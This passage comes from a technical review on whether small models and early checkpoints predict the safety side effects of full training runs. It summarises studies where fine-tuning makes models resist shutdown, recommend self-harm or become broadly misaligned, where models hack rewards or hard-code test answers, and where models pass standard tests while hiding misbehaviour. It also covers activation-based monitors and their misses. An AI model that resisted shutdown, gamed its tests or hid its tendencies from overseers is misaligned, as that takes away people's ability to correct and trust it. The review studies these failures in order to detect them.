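These thresholds apply only loosely to safety. A search succeeds if it finds one excellent candidate, even if it misjudges many mediocre ones, but a developer deciding which runs to pass needs to be right about nearly all of them, particularly those near the limit. An r² computed over all runs can also be high even when the predictions fail for a small group of them. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) gives an example from metallurgy, where a quick hardness test is used in place of a slow test of tensile strength. Hardness and strength usually rise together within a family of alloys, but hidden pores can make a part break early, and the hardness test misses them because it only presses on the surface. A few porous parts would barely change the overall r², even though they are the parts an inspector most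 needs to find.

Mikkola and colleagues developed a safeguard against bad sources. In their demonstration, a standard search given an irrelevant cheap source, at a fifth of the cost, never did as well as a search that used only the expensive source. They suspect that it spent too much of its budget discovering that the two sources were unrelated. Their method runs a more conservative search alongside the multi-fidelity one. It makes the multi-fidelity search's suggested measurement only if the combined model is confident enough about the point the conservative search would have chosen and the suggested measurement is informative enough for its cost. Otherwise it makes the expensive measurement. They prove that, with high probability, the result is not much worse than using the expensive source alone, but the proof assumes that the kernel is known, which is far from true for a developer with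 ten reviews.

### Estimating the parameters from a few reviews

The usual way to set ρ, the length scales and the variances is maximum marginal likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed results most probable. Rex and colleagues split the quantity it maximises into a term that rewards a close fit and a term that penalises complicated functions. The 200 proxy results can determine the proxy's own kernel fairly well, but the parameters that concern the discrepancy, including ρ, have to be estimated from the ten full reviews. With six inputs, there are nine such parameters: six length scales, a mean, a variance and ρ. Seed noise adds a tenth.

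Even ρ alone is hard to estimate precisely. If the discrepancies in the worked example are independent and the ten reviewed runs have a typical spread of proxy readings, a straight-line fit estimates ρ with a standard error of about 3 / (4 × √9) = 0.25. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.1. With five reviews, it runs from 0.3 to 2.7.

An error in ρ matters most for runs with unusually high proxy readings, which are often the runs that worry a developer. For a run whose reading is 8 points above the average of the reviewed runs, an error of 0.25 in ρ moves the prediction by 2 points. Including the uncertainty in ρ and in the mean of δ raises the standard deviation of the prediction from 3 to about 3.7. If the predicted result is 5 points below the limit, the chance of exceeding it rises from 4.8 to about 9 percent. A developer that treated its best estimate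 of ρ as exact would understate the risk by nearly half. Le Gratiet warned in a 2011 paper that predictions may understate the variance in this way, and offered a Bayesian version that carries the uncertainty about ρ and the variances through to the prediction.

Software often restricts ρ to keep the estimate stable. *MF-SCBO* (2026) confines it to between 0 and 2, while Toal and the default settings of SMT allow −5 to 5. The narrower range may suit simulators, but it rules out a proxy that falls as the risk rises. The count of suspicious words fell in this way in Google's penalised run, so a model with ρ restricted to zero or above could at best have given it no weight.

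A handful of reviews also cannot establish whether a proxy meets the published thresholds. If the true correlation is 0.89, a typical 95 percent interval from ten reviewed runs is about 0.61 to 0.97, so r² could be between 0.37 and 0.95. That range includes proxies that Toal would recommend and proxies that never helped in Toal's tests. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues calculated r² from 100 pairs of measurements and acknowledge that it is hard to estimate beforehand. Even with 100 pairs, the interval for r² would be about 0.72 to 0.86.

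A developer can reduce the problem by describing runs with fewer inputs or by using the same length scales for the proxy and the discrepancy. It can also add reviews from earlier model generations if it has reason to think that the relation between proxy and review has not changed. To test whether the proxy helps, it can predict each reviewed run from the other nine, with and without the proxy, and compare the errors. Le Gratiet's recursive form includes a fast procedure for this kind of check. If the proxy doesn't improve the predictions, the developer should rely on the full reviews alone.

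## How well do small and short runs predict the performance of large ones?

Researchers have tested small and short runs as proxies mostly in pretraining, where the outcome was loss or benchmark accuracy, not safety. Loss is the average of −log *p* over unfamiliar text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions the model answers correctly. Loss is easy for a proxy to predict because it has little noise and changes smoothly with model size. Most safety outcomes are rarer and noisier, so proxies will probably do worse on them than in the studies below.

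### Value, ranking and threshold

How good a proxy has to be depends on the decision. Write ŷ(x) for the predicted result of run *x*, y(x) for the true result and *t* for the developer's limit. A developer might need any of the following:

- **The right value:** |ŷ(x) − y(x)| is small.
- **The right ranking:** for two runs A and B, ŷ(A) − ŷ(B) has the same sign as y(A) − y(B).
- **The right side of the limit:** ŷ(x) exceeds *t* exactly when y(x) does.

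A team choosing a corpus (a body of training text) needs only the ranking, because it will use the best corpus regardless of its absolute quality. A safety screen has to predict whether each run's rate of misbehaviour is above or below a limit. If a small model always shows half the full-size model's rate, it ranks the runs perfectly, but a run with a true rate of 20 percent would show only 10 percent and pass a limit of 12 percent.

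A few full reviews can correct an error of that kind. If 200 runs are ranked perfectly, a developer can review the middle run, then the middle of whichever half contains the limit, and keep halving until they find the cut-off, which takes about eight reviews. If the ranking is imperfect, no cut-off fully separates the good runs from the bad ones. Errors in value don't matter for runs far from the limit. If a run's true rate is 25 percent and the prediction is 40 percent, the decision is the same as long as both are on the same side of the limit.

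### Comparing training corpora

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changing the training data affects small and large models similarly. They trained models of several sizes on ten corpora and measured the loss on six test sets. The largest models had 760 million parameters (adjustable weights). Models with 57 million parameters took 175 times less computation to train, and their losses across the ten corpora generally correlated strongly with those of the largest models. The smallest models had about 40 million parameters and took 370 times less computation. Their losses still correlated strongly on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

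On two multiple-choice tests, small models answered no better than chance, yet their losses tracked those of the large models. The probability a model assigns to a right answer can rise long before the model starts choosing that answer. The same might be true of misbehaviour. If so, a developer would learn more from the probability a small model gives to a harmful answer than from counting its harmful answers.

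The ten corpora were very different, which makes a high correlation easier to get. One contained only Wikipedia articles, another only documentation files from code repositories, and a third consisted of examples selected because they hurt performance. Fine-tuning runs that differ by a few percent of their data would be much harder to tell apart. Also, with only ten corpora, an observed correlation of 0.95 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99.

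*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) was a larger experiment with more similar corpora, some of which were variants of each other with different filtering or mixing. The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. They ranked the corpora by the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten benchmarks, then checked how often the smaller models' results correctly predicted the better of two corpora. Predictions from 150-million-parameter models, which took about 2 percent as much computation to train as the 1-billion-parameter models, were right about 80 percent of the time and wrong for about 60 of the 300 possible pairs.

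The result depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models could rank corpora by their effect on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the target computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only better-than-trivial predictions came from partly trained models of the full target size. A benchmark was easier to predict if scores differed widely between corpora or varied little between seeds. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used the same models and found that the ratio of the first kind of variation to the second, measured in small models, predicts how often the small models' rankings hold at the larger size.

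Seed noise also limits how well any proxy could predict large runs. For some corpora, the accuracy of the largest models had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds. If two corpora truly differ by 1 point and each has a standard deviation of 2 points, one full-size run on each would rank them in the wrong order 36 percent of the time, and averaging three runs on each would still do so 27 percent of the time.

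A better metric can improve predictions as much as a bigger model can. On two programming benchmarks, small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be useful in comparing training corpora. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, they ranked about 80 percent of corpus pairs correctly. Two mathematics benchmarks showed no such improvement.

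Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*) ran worked solutions through each small model and recorded statistics such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most probable guesses. With models of 4 million parameters and about a hundred-thousandth of the target computation, their best statistic ranked more than 85 percent of the DataDecide pairs correctly. But they chose it from 80 candidates after seeing the results, so it might do less well on new corpora. They found that no statistic was best for every purpose.

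These percentages can be compared with the thresholds for co-kriging in engineering by converting them to r². If the small and large results are jointly normal, ranking 80 percent of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, or an r² of 0.65, and ranking 85 percent correctly corresponds to an r² of 0.79. Toal never saw co-kriging help when r² was below 0.5 and recommended it only when r² was above 0.9, so both proxies fall in the range where co-kriging sometimes helps.

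### A change of learning rate can reverse the ranking

At each size, the DataDecide models all had the same training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that comparing corpora this way is misleading, because different corpora suit different settings and a developer will tune the settings before a full-scale run. They compared 23 corpora in more than 20,000 training runs, with target models of up to 1 billion parameters, and tuned each target model's settings for its corpus.

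The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, affected the rankings more than any other setting. In one comparison, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on a well-known web corpus than on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. A slightly higher learning rate reversed the order, although both rates were typical choices.

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by approximating a single training step. Let *g* be the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the loss on a separate validation text, H the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, and η the learning rate. One step changes the validation loss by approximately

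Δ ≈ −η · (g_val · g) + (η² / 2) · gᵀHg

The first term measures alignment, or how much a step that reduces the training loss also reduces the validation loss. The second measures curvature. If the loss surface bends upwards along the step, a long step overshoots and loses some of the gain. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but quarters the second, so at very low rates only alignment matters.

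Suppose, with invented numbers, that corpus A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 10, while corpus B has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature of 4:

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0078 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.050 | −0.060 | B |

The two corpora switch order at the learning rate where the two expressions are equal, η = 2 × (1.0 − 0.8) / (10 − 4) ≈ 0.067. The closer the corpora are in alignment, the lower the learning rate at which curvature can reverse their order. The formula illustrates why reversals happen, but it cannot predict where one would occur in real training because real training takes many thousands of steps.

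As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a tiny learning rate, between a tenth and a hundredth of the usual one. They measured how well the small models' rankings matched the large models' using Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation calculated on positions in the ranking instead of scores. At standard rates, this correlation was below 0.75 for all three small models they tried. At rates below 10⁻⁴ it rose above 0.92, and for one pairing of a 125-million-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter target it exceeded 0.95. For many individual kinds of text, the correlation at standard rates was near zero or negative. They also proved, for a simplified class of models, that a low enough rate preserves the order that infinitely wide models would give.

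This remedy may not carry over to safety review. It estimates how good a corpus could be with the best settings, whereas a safety review concerns a run with the settings it actually had. If a high learning rate contributes to a side effect, a small model trained at a tiny rate might not show it. The experiments also covered only single-pass pretraining, but fine-tuning often repeats its data. The finding that two proxy runs with almost the same settings can lead to opposite conclusions is more transferable. A developer could test for this by repeating a few proxy runs at a neighbouring learning rate. If their ranking changes, the surrogate model should treat the proxy as noisy.

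### Predicting the value at full scale

To predict a value instead of a ranking, researchers usually train models at several small sizes and extend the trend. The trend for loss is called a scaling law, and a common form is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the small runs.

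Scaling laws fitted to small runs can predict the loss of much larger ones well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used 1,000 times less computation. But it also cites several findings that such laws hold only while the composition of the pretraining data stays the same.

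Very small models can also follow scaling laws, but only with a lot of tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They found no visible law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models need more tuning because a smaller share of settings works well for them. About 8 percent of random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28 percent for a model of 134 million. Such a search is practical at the smallest size because, by their estimate, a single run with a billion parameters takes as much computation as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

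Extending the law much further is risky even after this tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted it to several separate samples of runs, and the curves were similar near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss. This uncertainty affected their comparison of two language model designs that differ in where they place a normalisation step. The design that most developers now use did better at every size where the law was reliable. Beyond those sizes, the extrapolated curves showed the other design doing better if each design had its own irreducible loss, and the standard design doing better if they shared one. Lourie and colleagues could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

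Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to changes in the model with the data held fixed. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, so their abilities can be predicted from loss alone. This no longer holds when the data changes. Since runs awaiting safety review differ mainly in their data, the best results on scaling laws do not apply to them.

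Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or had no trend. Small choices in the analysis also changed the results. On one conversational question-answering task, the trend favoured one pretraining corpus when the researchers measured loss on web text and a different corpus when they measured it on program code.

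Even for choosing between corpora, extrapolation has not yet beaten a simple ranking. DataDecide tested eight extrapolation methods, most of which predicted loss from computation and then accuracy from loss. None made better decisions than ranking the corpora at one small model size with the same amount of computation. Extrapolation can in principle show that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot, but estimating the extra constants seems to add as much error as modelling the trend removes. A surrogate model fitted to ten full reviews has a similar problem when it estimates its own parameters.

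A proxy can also have a consistent bias. König and colleagues describe one in privacy research, a field closer to safety than those behind most of this evidence. To find out whether a model would leak its pretraining data, researchers often fine-tune it on the data for several passes, because repeating pretraining would take too much computation. Models memorise repeated examples more strongly than examples they see once, so this test tends to overstate the leakage. More proxy runs would not reveal this bias, but a surrogate model could correct it if it also had some full results for comparison.

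### Stopping a run early

A short run can be a full-size model stopped partway through training. This avoids differences between small and large models, but assumes that the runs' ranking will not change later in training. In DataDecide, partly trained models ranked the corpora as well as fully trained smaller models that had used the same amount of computation. A developer that already saves checkpoints can therefore compare runs without training extra models.

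Values are again harder to predict than rankings. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint from the middle does not yet include that reduction. In the 2026 scaling-law study by Lourie and colleagues, including this final phase in the small runs cut the squared error of the extrapolation by 98 percent.

Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to forecast its final accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into training. Forecasts from their statistics on worked solutions had a typical error of 2.4 percentage points across ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation alone. The error on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.1 to 6.9 points. These results show how predictable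 one run was over time, but not whether the method could tell a normal run from an unusual one.

### Why a good ranking can miss the worst runs

A rank correlation averages over all runs, while a safety screen is looking for a few extreme ones. Suppose that 10 of 200 runs would fail a full review and that the developer reviews the runs with the worst proxy results. If proxy and full results are jointly normal, the developer would find the following numbers of failing runs on average:

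| Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Failing runs found in 10 reviews | Failing runs found in 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 78% | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.88 | 85% | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 7.5 | 9.5 |

With a proxy as good as DataDecide's 150-million-parameter models, the developer would thus find about half of the failing runs in ten reviews. At a rank correlation of 0.95, which Wang and colleagues reached only with special settings, the developer would still miss a quarter of them. With twice as many reviews, the developer would find about two more failing runs at every correlation in the table.

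The 2014 essay *Why the tails come apart* explains the general effect with examples from sport. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest players are not the best, because agility and coordination matter too. Very tall people are rare, so few of them are also exceptionally agile, while some of the many people who are merely tall are agile enough to play better than the tallest. Similarly, the worst training run will often have a high proxy result and an unusually bad discrepancy, rather than the highest proxy result.

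A reader of the essay adds in a comment that any narrow slice of the data, not only the tail, has a weaker correlation than the whole, because narrowing the data removes most of the real variation but leaves the error as large as before. If the rank correlation over all runs is 0.95, the correlation among the 5 percent with the highest proxy results is only about 0.76. A developer who has narrowed 200 runs to the ten most suspicious should expect the same proxy to be much less useful for choosing among those ten.

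Assuming normal distributions is fairly optimistic, because it implies that the proxy is as accurate for extreme runs as for ordinary ones. The worst runs may instead have a cause that the proxy cannot detect. Suppose a proxy ranks 197 of 200 runs in the right order but places the three worst in the middle. The rank correlation is still 0.98. If it ranks those three as the safest, the correlation is 0.91 and 97 percent of pairs are in the right order. The developer would judge the proxy excellent and pass the three worst runs without a safety review.

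König and colleagues describe two ways in which this can happen. First, some abilities appear only above a certain model size, so smaller experiments cannot reveal them. Second, estimates of a model's benchmark score from a small subset of the questions fail for the most capable models, which matter most when searching for the best one. König and colleagues conclude that proxy experiments alone cannot establish whether their results hold at a larger scale, so researchers have to check with larger runs. For a safety screen, those larger runs must include some that the proxy rated as safe, because reviewing only the suspicious ones would miss the three runs in the example.

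## Do small models and early checkpoints reveal the safety problems of full runs?

Small models and short runs can often rank training datasets by their effect on loss or benchmark accuracy. Researchers have only recently tested these proxies on side effects. A side effect that appears in a small model usually appears in somewhat larger ones. There is much less evidence about cases where the small model or early checkpoint shows no side effect but the full run does.

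### How often side effects carry over

The largest test is *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), from the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley. It collects 6,575 fine-tuning datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways that someone reading the data would not expect. Most contain about 150 examples. The eight behaviours they produce include resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm and talking like a person from the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions with ordinary answers, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

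Ye and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to identify all the datasets. They fine-tuned it on each dataset, asked it 75 to 96 questions about the behaviour, and had another AI model grade the answers. They then fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and three larger Qwen models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion, on every dataset. They counted a side effect as transferring to a model if the behaviour was significantly more common after fine-tuning than before.

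By this measure, 72 percent of the datasets transferred to all five models. More than 90 percent transferred to the Llama models and 82 percent to the 14-billion-parameter model, which is eight times larger than the one used to find them. The share that transferred to all five ranged from 55 percent for encouraging drunk driving to 85 percent for the nineteenth-century persona.

The failures were concentrated in certain datasets. Of the 82 datasets that affected the 14-billion-parameter model, 72 (88 percent) also affected the other four models. If each of those four had responded independently with a probability of 90 percent, only about 66 percent of the datasets would have affected them all. This supports Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the side effects are largely properties of the data and not of one model.

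The most surprising datasets transferred least often. Ye and colleagues measured surprise by asking three OpenAI models to read each dataset and choose which of the eight behaviours it would cause. Of the datasets that all three models judged correctly, 84 percent transferred to all five models, compared with only 53 percent of those that all three got wrong. Developers most need a small-model test when reading the data gives no warning, but that is also when the small model's result is least likely to hold in other models.

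The transfer rates are probably somewhat too high, because Ye and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before any fine-tuning. They later found that ordinary training data could also raise some of the behaviours above that baseline. For a follow-up collection, they used a stricter test that required a dataset's effect to exceed the average effect of 40 random samples of ordinary data by three standard deviations. The transfer rates don't use this test, so they include some changes that almost any fine-tuning would have caused.

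### Could people have predicted the effects?

Ye and colleagues also asked machine learning researchers to read datasets and predict their side effects. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 participants about 64 datasets. In 63 percent of trials, the participants named a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86 percent.

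Random guessing does so well because most of the datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so giving that answer every time would have been right about 67 percent of the time, more often than the researchers were. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning simply made the model more willing to discuss shutdown, where it had previously given disclaimers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered shutdown resistance in most of the trials where it failed to name the behaviour that the dataset was chosen for.

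The comparison is clearer if only the intended behaviour counts as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol still did far better than the researchers by this measure, and was right in 57 percent of trials compared with their 21 percent. Random guessing would be right in 12.5 percent.

### False alarms and missed problems

A developer that uses a small model to decide which runs to clear needs to know how often the small model would miss a problem. Ye and colleagues' study measures how often a small model's alarms are correct, but it cannot measure the miss rate because every dataset in it had already affected the small model.

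Suppose a developer has 1,000 datasets, of which 100 cause a side effect in the small model. The first row of this table uses the study's 82 percent transfer rate for the 14-billion-parameter model. In the second row, *m* is the number of missed problems:

| | Side effect in large model | No side effect in large model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Side effect in small model** | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| **No side effect in small model** | *m* | 900 − *m* | 900 |

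The transfer rate, or the share of datasets affecting the small model that also affect the large one, doesn't determine how many of the large model's problems the small model misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 datasets affect the small model and 82 of those also affect the large one, for a transfer rate of 82 percent. If 1 percent of the other 900 datasets affect the large model, the small model misses 9 of 91 problems, or about 10 percent. If 10 percent do, it misses 90 of 172, or about 52 percent. Estimating the share missed would require training the large model on datasets that had no effect on the small one.

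Research on memorisation has measured both false alarms and missed cases. Memorisation is a safety problem when a model can reproduce private text from its training data. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tested a classifier that flagged the 1 percent of training sequences most likely to be memorised. As the models grew, a larger share of the flagged sequences were memorised, but the classifier caught a smaller share of all memorised sequences. Larger models memorise more, so a fixed audit budget covers a smaller share of what they memorise. If 4 percent of sequences are memorised, even a perfect classifier that flags 1 percent finds only a quarter of them.

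*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced this forecasting problem, found that much smaller models were "not viable" for predicting which sequences a large model would memorise. Partly trained checkpoints of the large model were similarly poor predictors for the computation they used. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a miss is worse than a false alarm, because it means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a small trial run.

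### Problems that small models miss

Researchers have studied emergent misalignment across a wider range of model sizes than any other side effect. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on data such as bad medical advice can cause it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The insecure-code data from the original experiment seems to affect small models much less.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They also trained each model on secure code and subtracted that result from the insecure-code result to remove the general effect of fine-tuning. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed, and seven with neither. The correlation between size and added misalignment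 was 0.67, with GPT-4o included at an estimated 200 billion parameters. A developer that screened the insecure code on one of the smaller models would probably have passed it.

When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, though the larger ones were more affected (correlation 0.90). Tests on the small models therefore caught the obviously harmful data but mostly missed the subtler data. Ye and colleagues similarly found that predictable side effects carried over more often than surprising ones.

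Another example is a dataset of number sequences with sinister associations, which misaligned GPT-4o when the questions had a particular format. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

One possible explanation is that small models are worse at recognising what is wrong with the data. A reader of the post *Open problems in emergent misalignment* suggested this after finding that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers a third as often as one with 32 billion. A model that can't recognise a security hole can't tell insecure code from ordinary code. The explanation is untested, but if it is right, small models will tend not to show side effects that depend on a subtle flaw in the data.

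A surrogate model could correct for a constant ratio like this with a ρ of 3, provided that the small model misbehaved often enough for a test to detect it. If the large model misbehaves in 5 percent of answers, the small one does so in about 1.7 percent, and a test of 40 answers would miss the behaviour about half the time. More questions would fix this unless the behaviour is absent from the small model, because multiplying a rate of zero by 3 still gives zero.

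Size is also a poor guide among models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour and expressed each increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. Some of the averages were:

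| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.20 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.31 |

The eighth model, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method was applied to only part of its unusual architecture. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between size and susceptibility is about −0.12. This is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein, whose correlation depended on models above 200 billion parameters.

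Models of the same family and generation gave similar results in this experiment, but Gemma 4 was much less susceptible than Gemma 3. A developer would therefore do better to use a small model from the same generation as its full-size one. A relation between small and large models estimated on the previous generation may not hold for the current one.

The choice of safety test can also cause misses. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use, but broader tests found more discrimination in the same models. Deception and discrimination accounted for most of the large differences between models with identical scores on the eight questions. A single misalignment score could therefore make a small model look safe after its behaviour had changed.

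Fixes have carried over between model sizes more consistently than these side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic Fellows project from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents tested their methods on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For all ten problems, the method Chen and colleagues selected also worked on a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.

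This is good evidence that small models can be useful for developing safety training, but weaker evidence that they can be useful for screening. Chen and colleagues tried methods on the larger models only if they had succeeded on the smaller ones, so the experiment has the same gap as the second row of the table above. Also, a method that the agents optimised for hours to produce one particular change may well transfer more reliably than a weak, unintended side effect.

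### When misbehaviour appears during a run

An early checkpoint can only show problems that have already developed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before they became misaligned. A developer that stopped a run once performance on the task levelled off could easily miss the misalignment.

The results also show how much the stopping point matters. Each run lasted 40 steps, and seven combinations of model and seed ended up misaligned. The last checkpoints before misalignment appeared were at steps 8, 8, 12, 24, 28, 32 and 36. A test halfway through training would have caught three of the seven. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, when the models had learned an average of 39 percent of the task.

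Misalignment sometimes develops more gradually. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with 32-billion-parameter models and found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell, with some fluctuations. In runs like these, a developer could extrapolate from early checkpoints. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a model may show the narrow flaw in its training data slightly before it shows broad misalignment. It could therefore be worth testing for the narrow flaw separately.

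Misalignment from reinforcement learning often depends on a discovery, such as how to hack the reward, that the model may make at any point in training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking that misalignment rose when the model began to hack. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same in an independent experiment that gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. In runs where the model learned to hack, misalignment rose at about the same time, and by the end the model hacked in nearly every attempt. Runs where it never learned to hack showed no such rise.

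A checkpoint from before the model discovers a hack may show almost no sign of it. Suppose a hack initially appears in 0.1 percent of attempts and its odds double every ten steps. At step 50 it appears in about 3 percent of attempts, which a reviewer might dismiss as noise. At step 100 it appears in about half.

The most common form of cheating early in training may not remain the most common. *SimHack* (2026) describes coding tasks in which some attempts passed the example tests without solving the problem. Most of these attempts were simply incorrect programs, and only a few had the expected answers written into the code. Later in training, written-in answers dominated. A developer that ranked problems by their early frequency would have given written-in answers too low a priority.

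A run can also develop several problems in sequence. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer medical questions, using rewards from an automatic checker. The reward levelled off around step 50. The answers became much shorter around step 60, the model stopped searching for evidence around step 110, and it began mixing in other languages around step 140. A developer who stopped the run at step 100 would have seen only the first of these problems, the shorter answers. None of this happened when the researchers used a checker that gave a weaker signal.

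Some problems may appear only after more training than the standard run provides. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes two runs in which the model never exploited a flaw in the scoring, probably because it rarely produced the behaviour the flaw rewarded. The researchers suspect it would have found the flaw eventually. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method that suppressed emergent misalignment during one pass through the data stopped working when training continued. Reviews of shorter runs may therefore provide little evidence about a longer one.

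### Predicting the outcome from early signals

Measurements taken early in training can predict ordinary performance very accurately. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) predicted final accuracy with an r² of at least 0.92 in six domains, using the training settings and measurements from the first five passes through the data. The paper still warns against using such forecasts to stop runs automatically.

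Safety forecasts have so far been weaker. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a model that predicts future reward hacking from the course of training with an AUC of 0.82. Given one case that will lead to hacking and one that won't, the model assigns the higher risk to the first 82 percent of the time. That is useful for deciding what to review first, but too inaccurate for passing runs without a review.

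Nghiem and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activations to detect misalignment as it developed. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the activations had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They then fitted a statistical model on four datasets to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from these movements, and tested it on three other datasets.

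The test covered 468 checkpoints and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. Of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, the monitor missed about four, and it raised about five false alarms. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it gave a warning at or before the checkpoint where misaligned answers passed that limit. The transfer study did not measure misses. But the 468 checkpoints here came from only 36 runs, so they are far from independent, and Nghiem and colleagues say the monitor may need recalibrating for other models and training methods.

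Simpler internal measurements seem less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examined the size of training updates and the similarity between successive weight changes, and found no signal in either that consistently coincided with the start of misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor also did better than measures of overall change, which suggests that the direction activations move is more informative than the distance.

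### Tendencies that disappear before the end

A later checkpoint would normally seem more informative because it is closer to the finished model. An earlier one could show more if a bad tendency appears midway through training and is no longer visible at the end. The tendency may have disappeared, or the model may have learned to hide it, as Apollo Research fears.

No one seems to have clearly shown a safety problem appearing and then disappearing within a single ordinary run, but several findings make it plausible. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code and was then realigned by training on secure code. A developer that trained on both datasets in that order and tested only the final model might have missed the problem. *An Emergent Mirage* found that misalignment and realignment were both very sensitive to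 minor features of the data.

A model can also pass standard tests while remaining misaligned. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment left models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved in certain contexts. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training before misalignment appeared, but when given adversarial prompts, the early-stopped 235-billion-parameter model behaved much like the fully trained one. The early-stopped 671-billion-parameter model did not. Adversarial prompts might therefore make early checkpoints more useful as proxies, because they can reveal a tendency before it appears in ordinary conversation.

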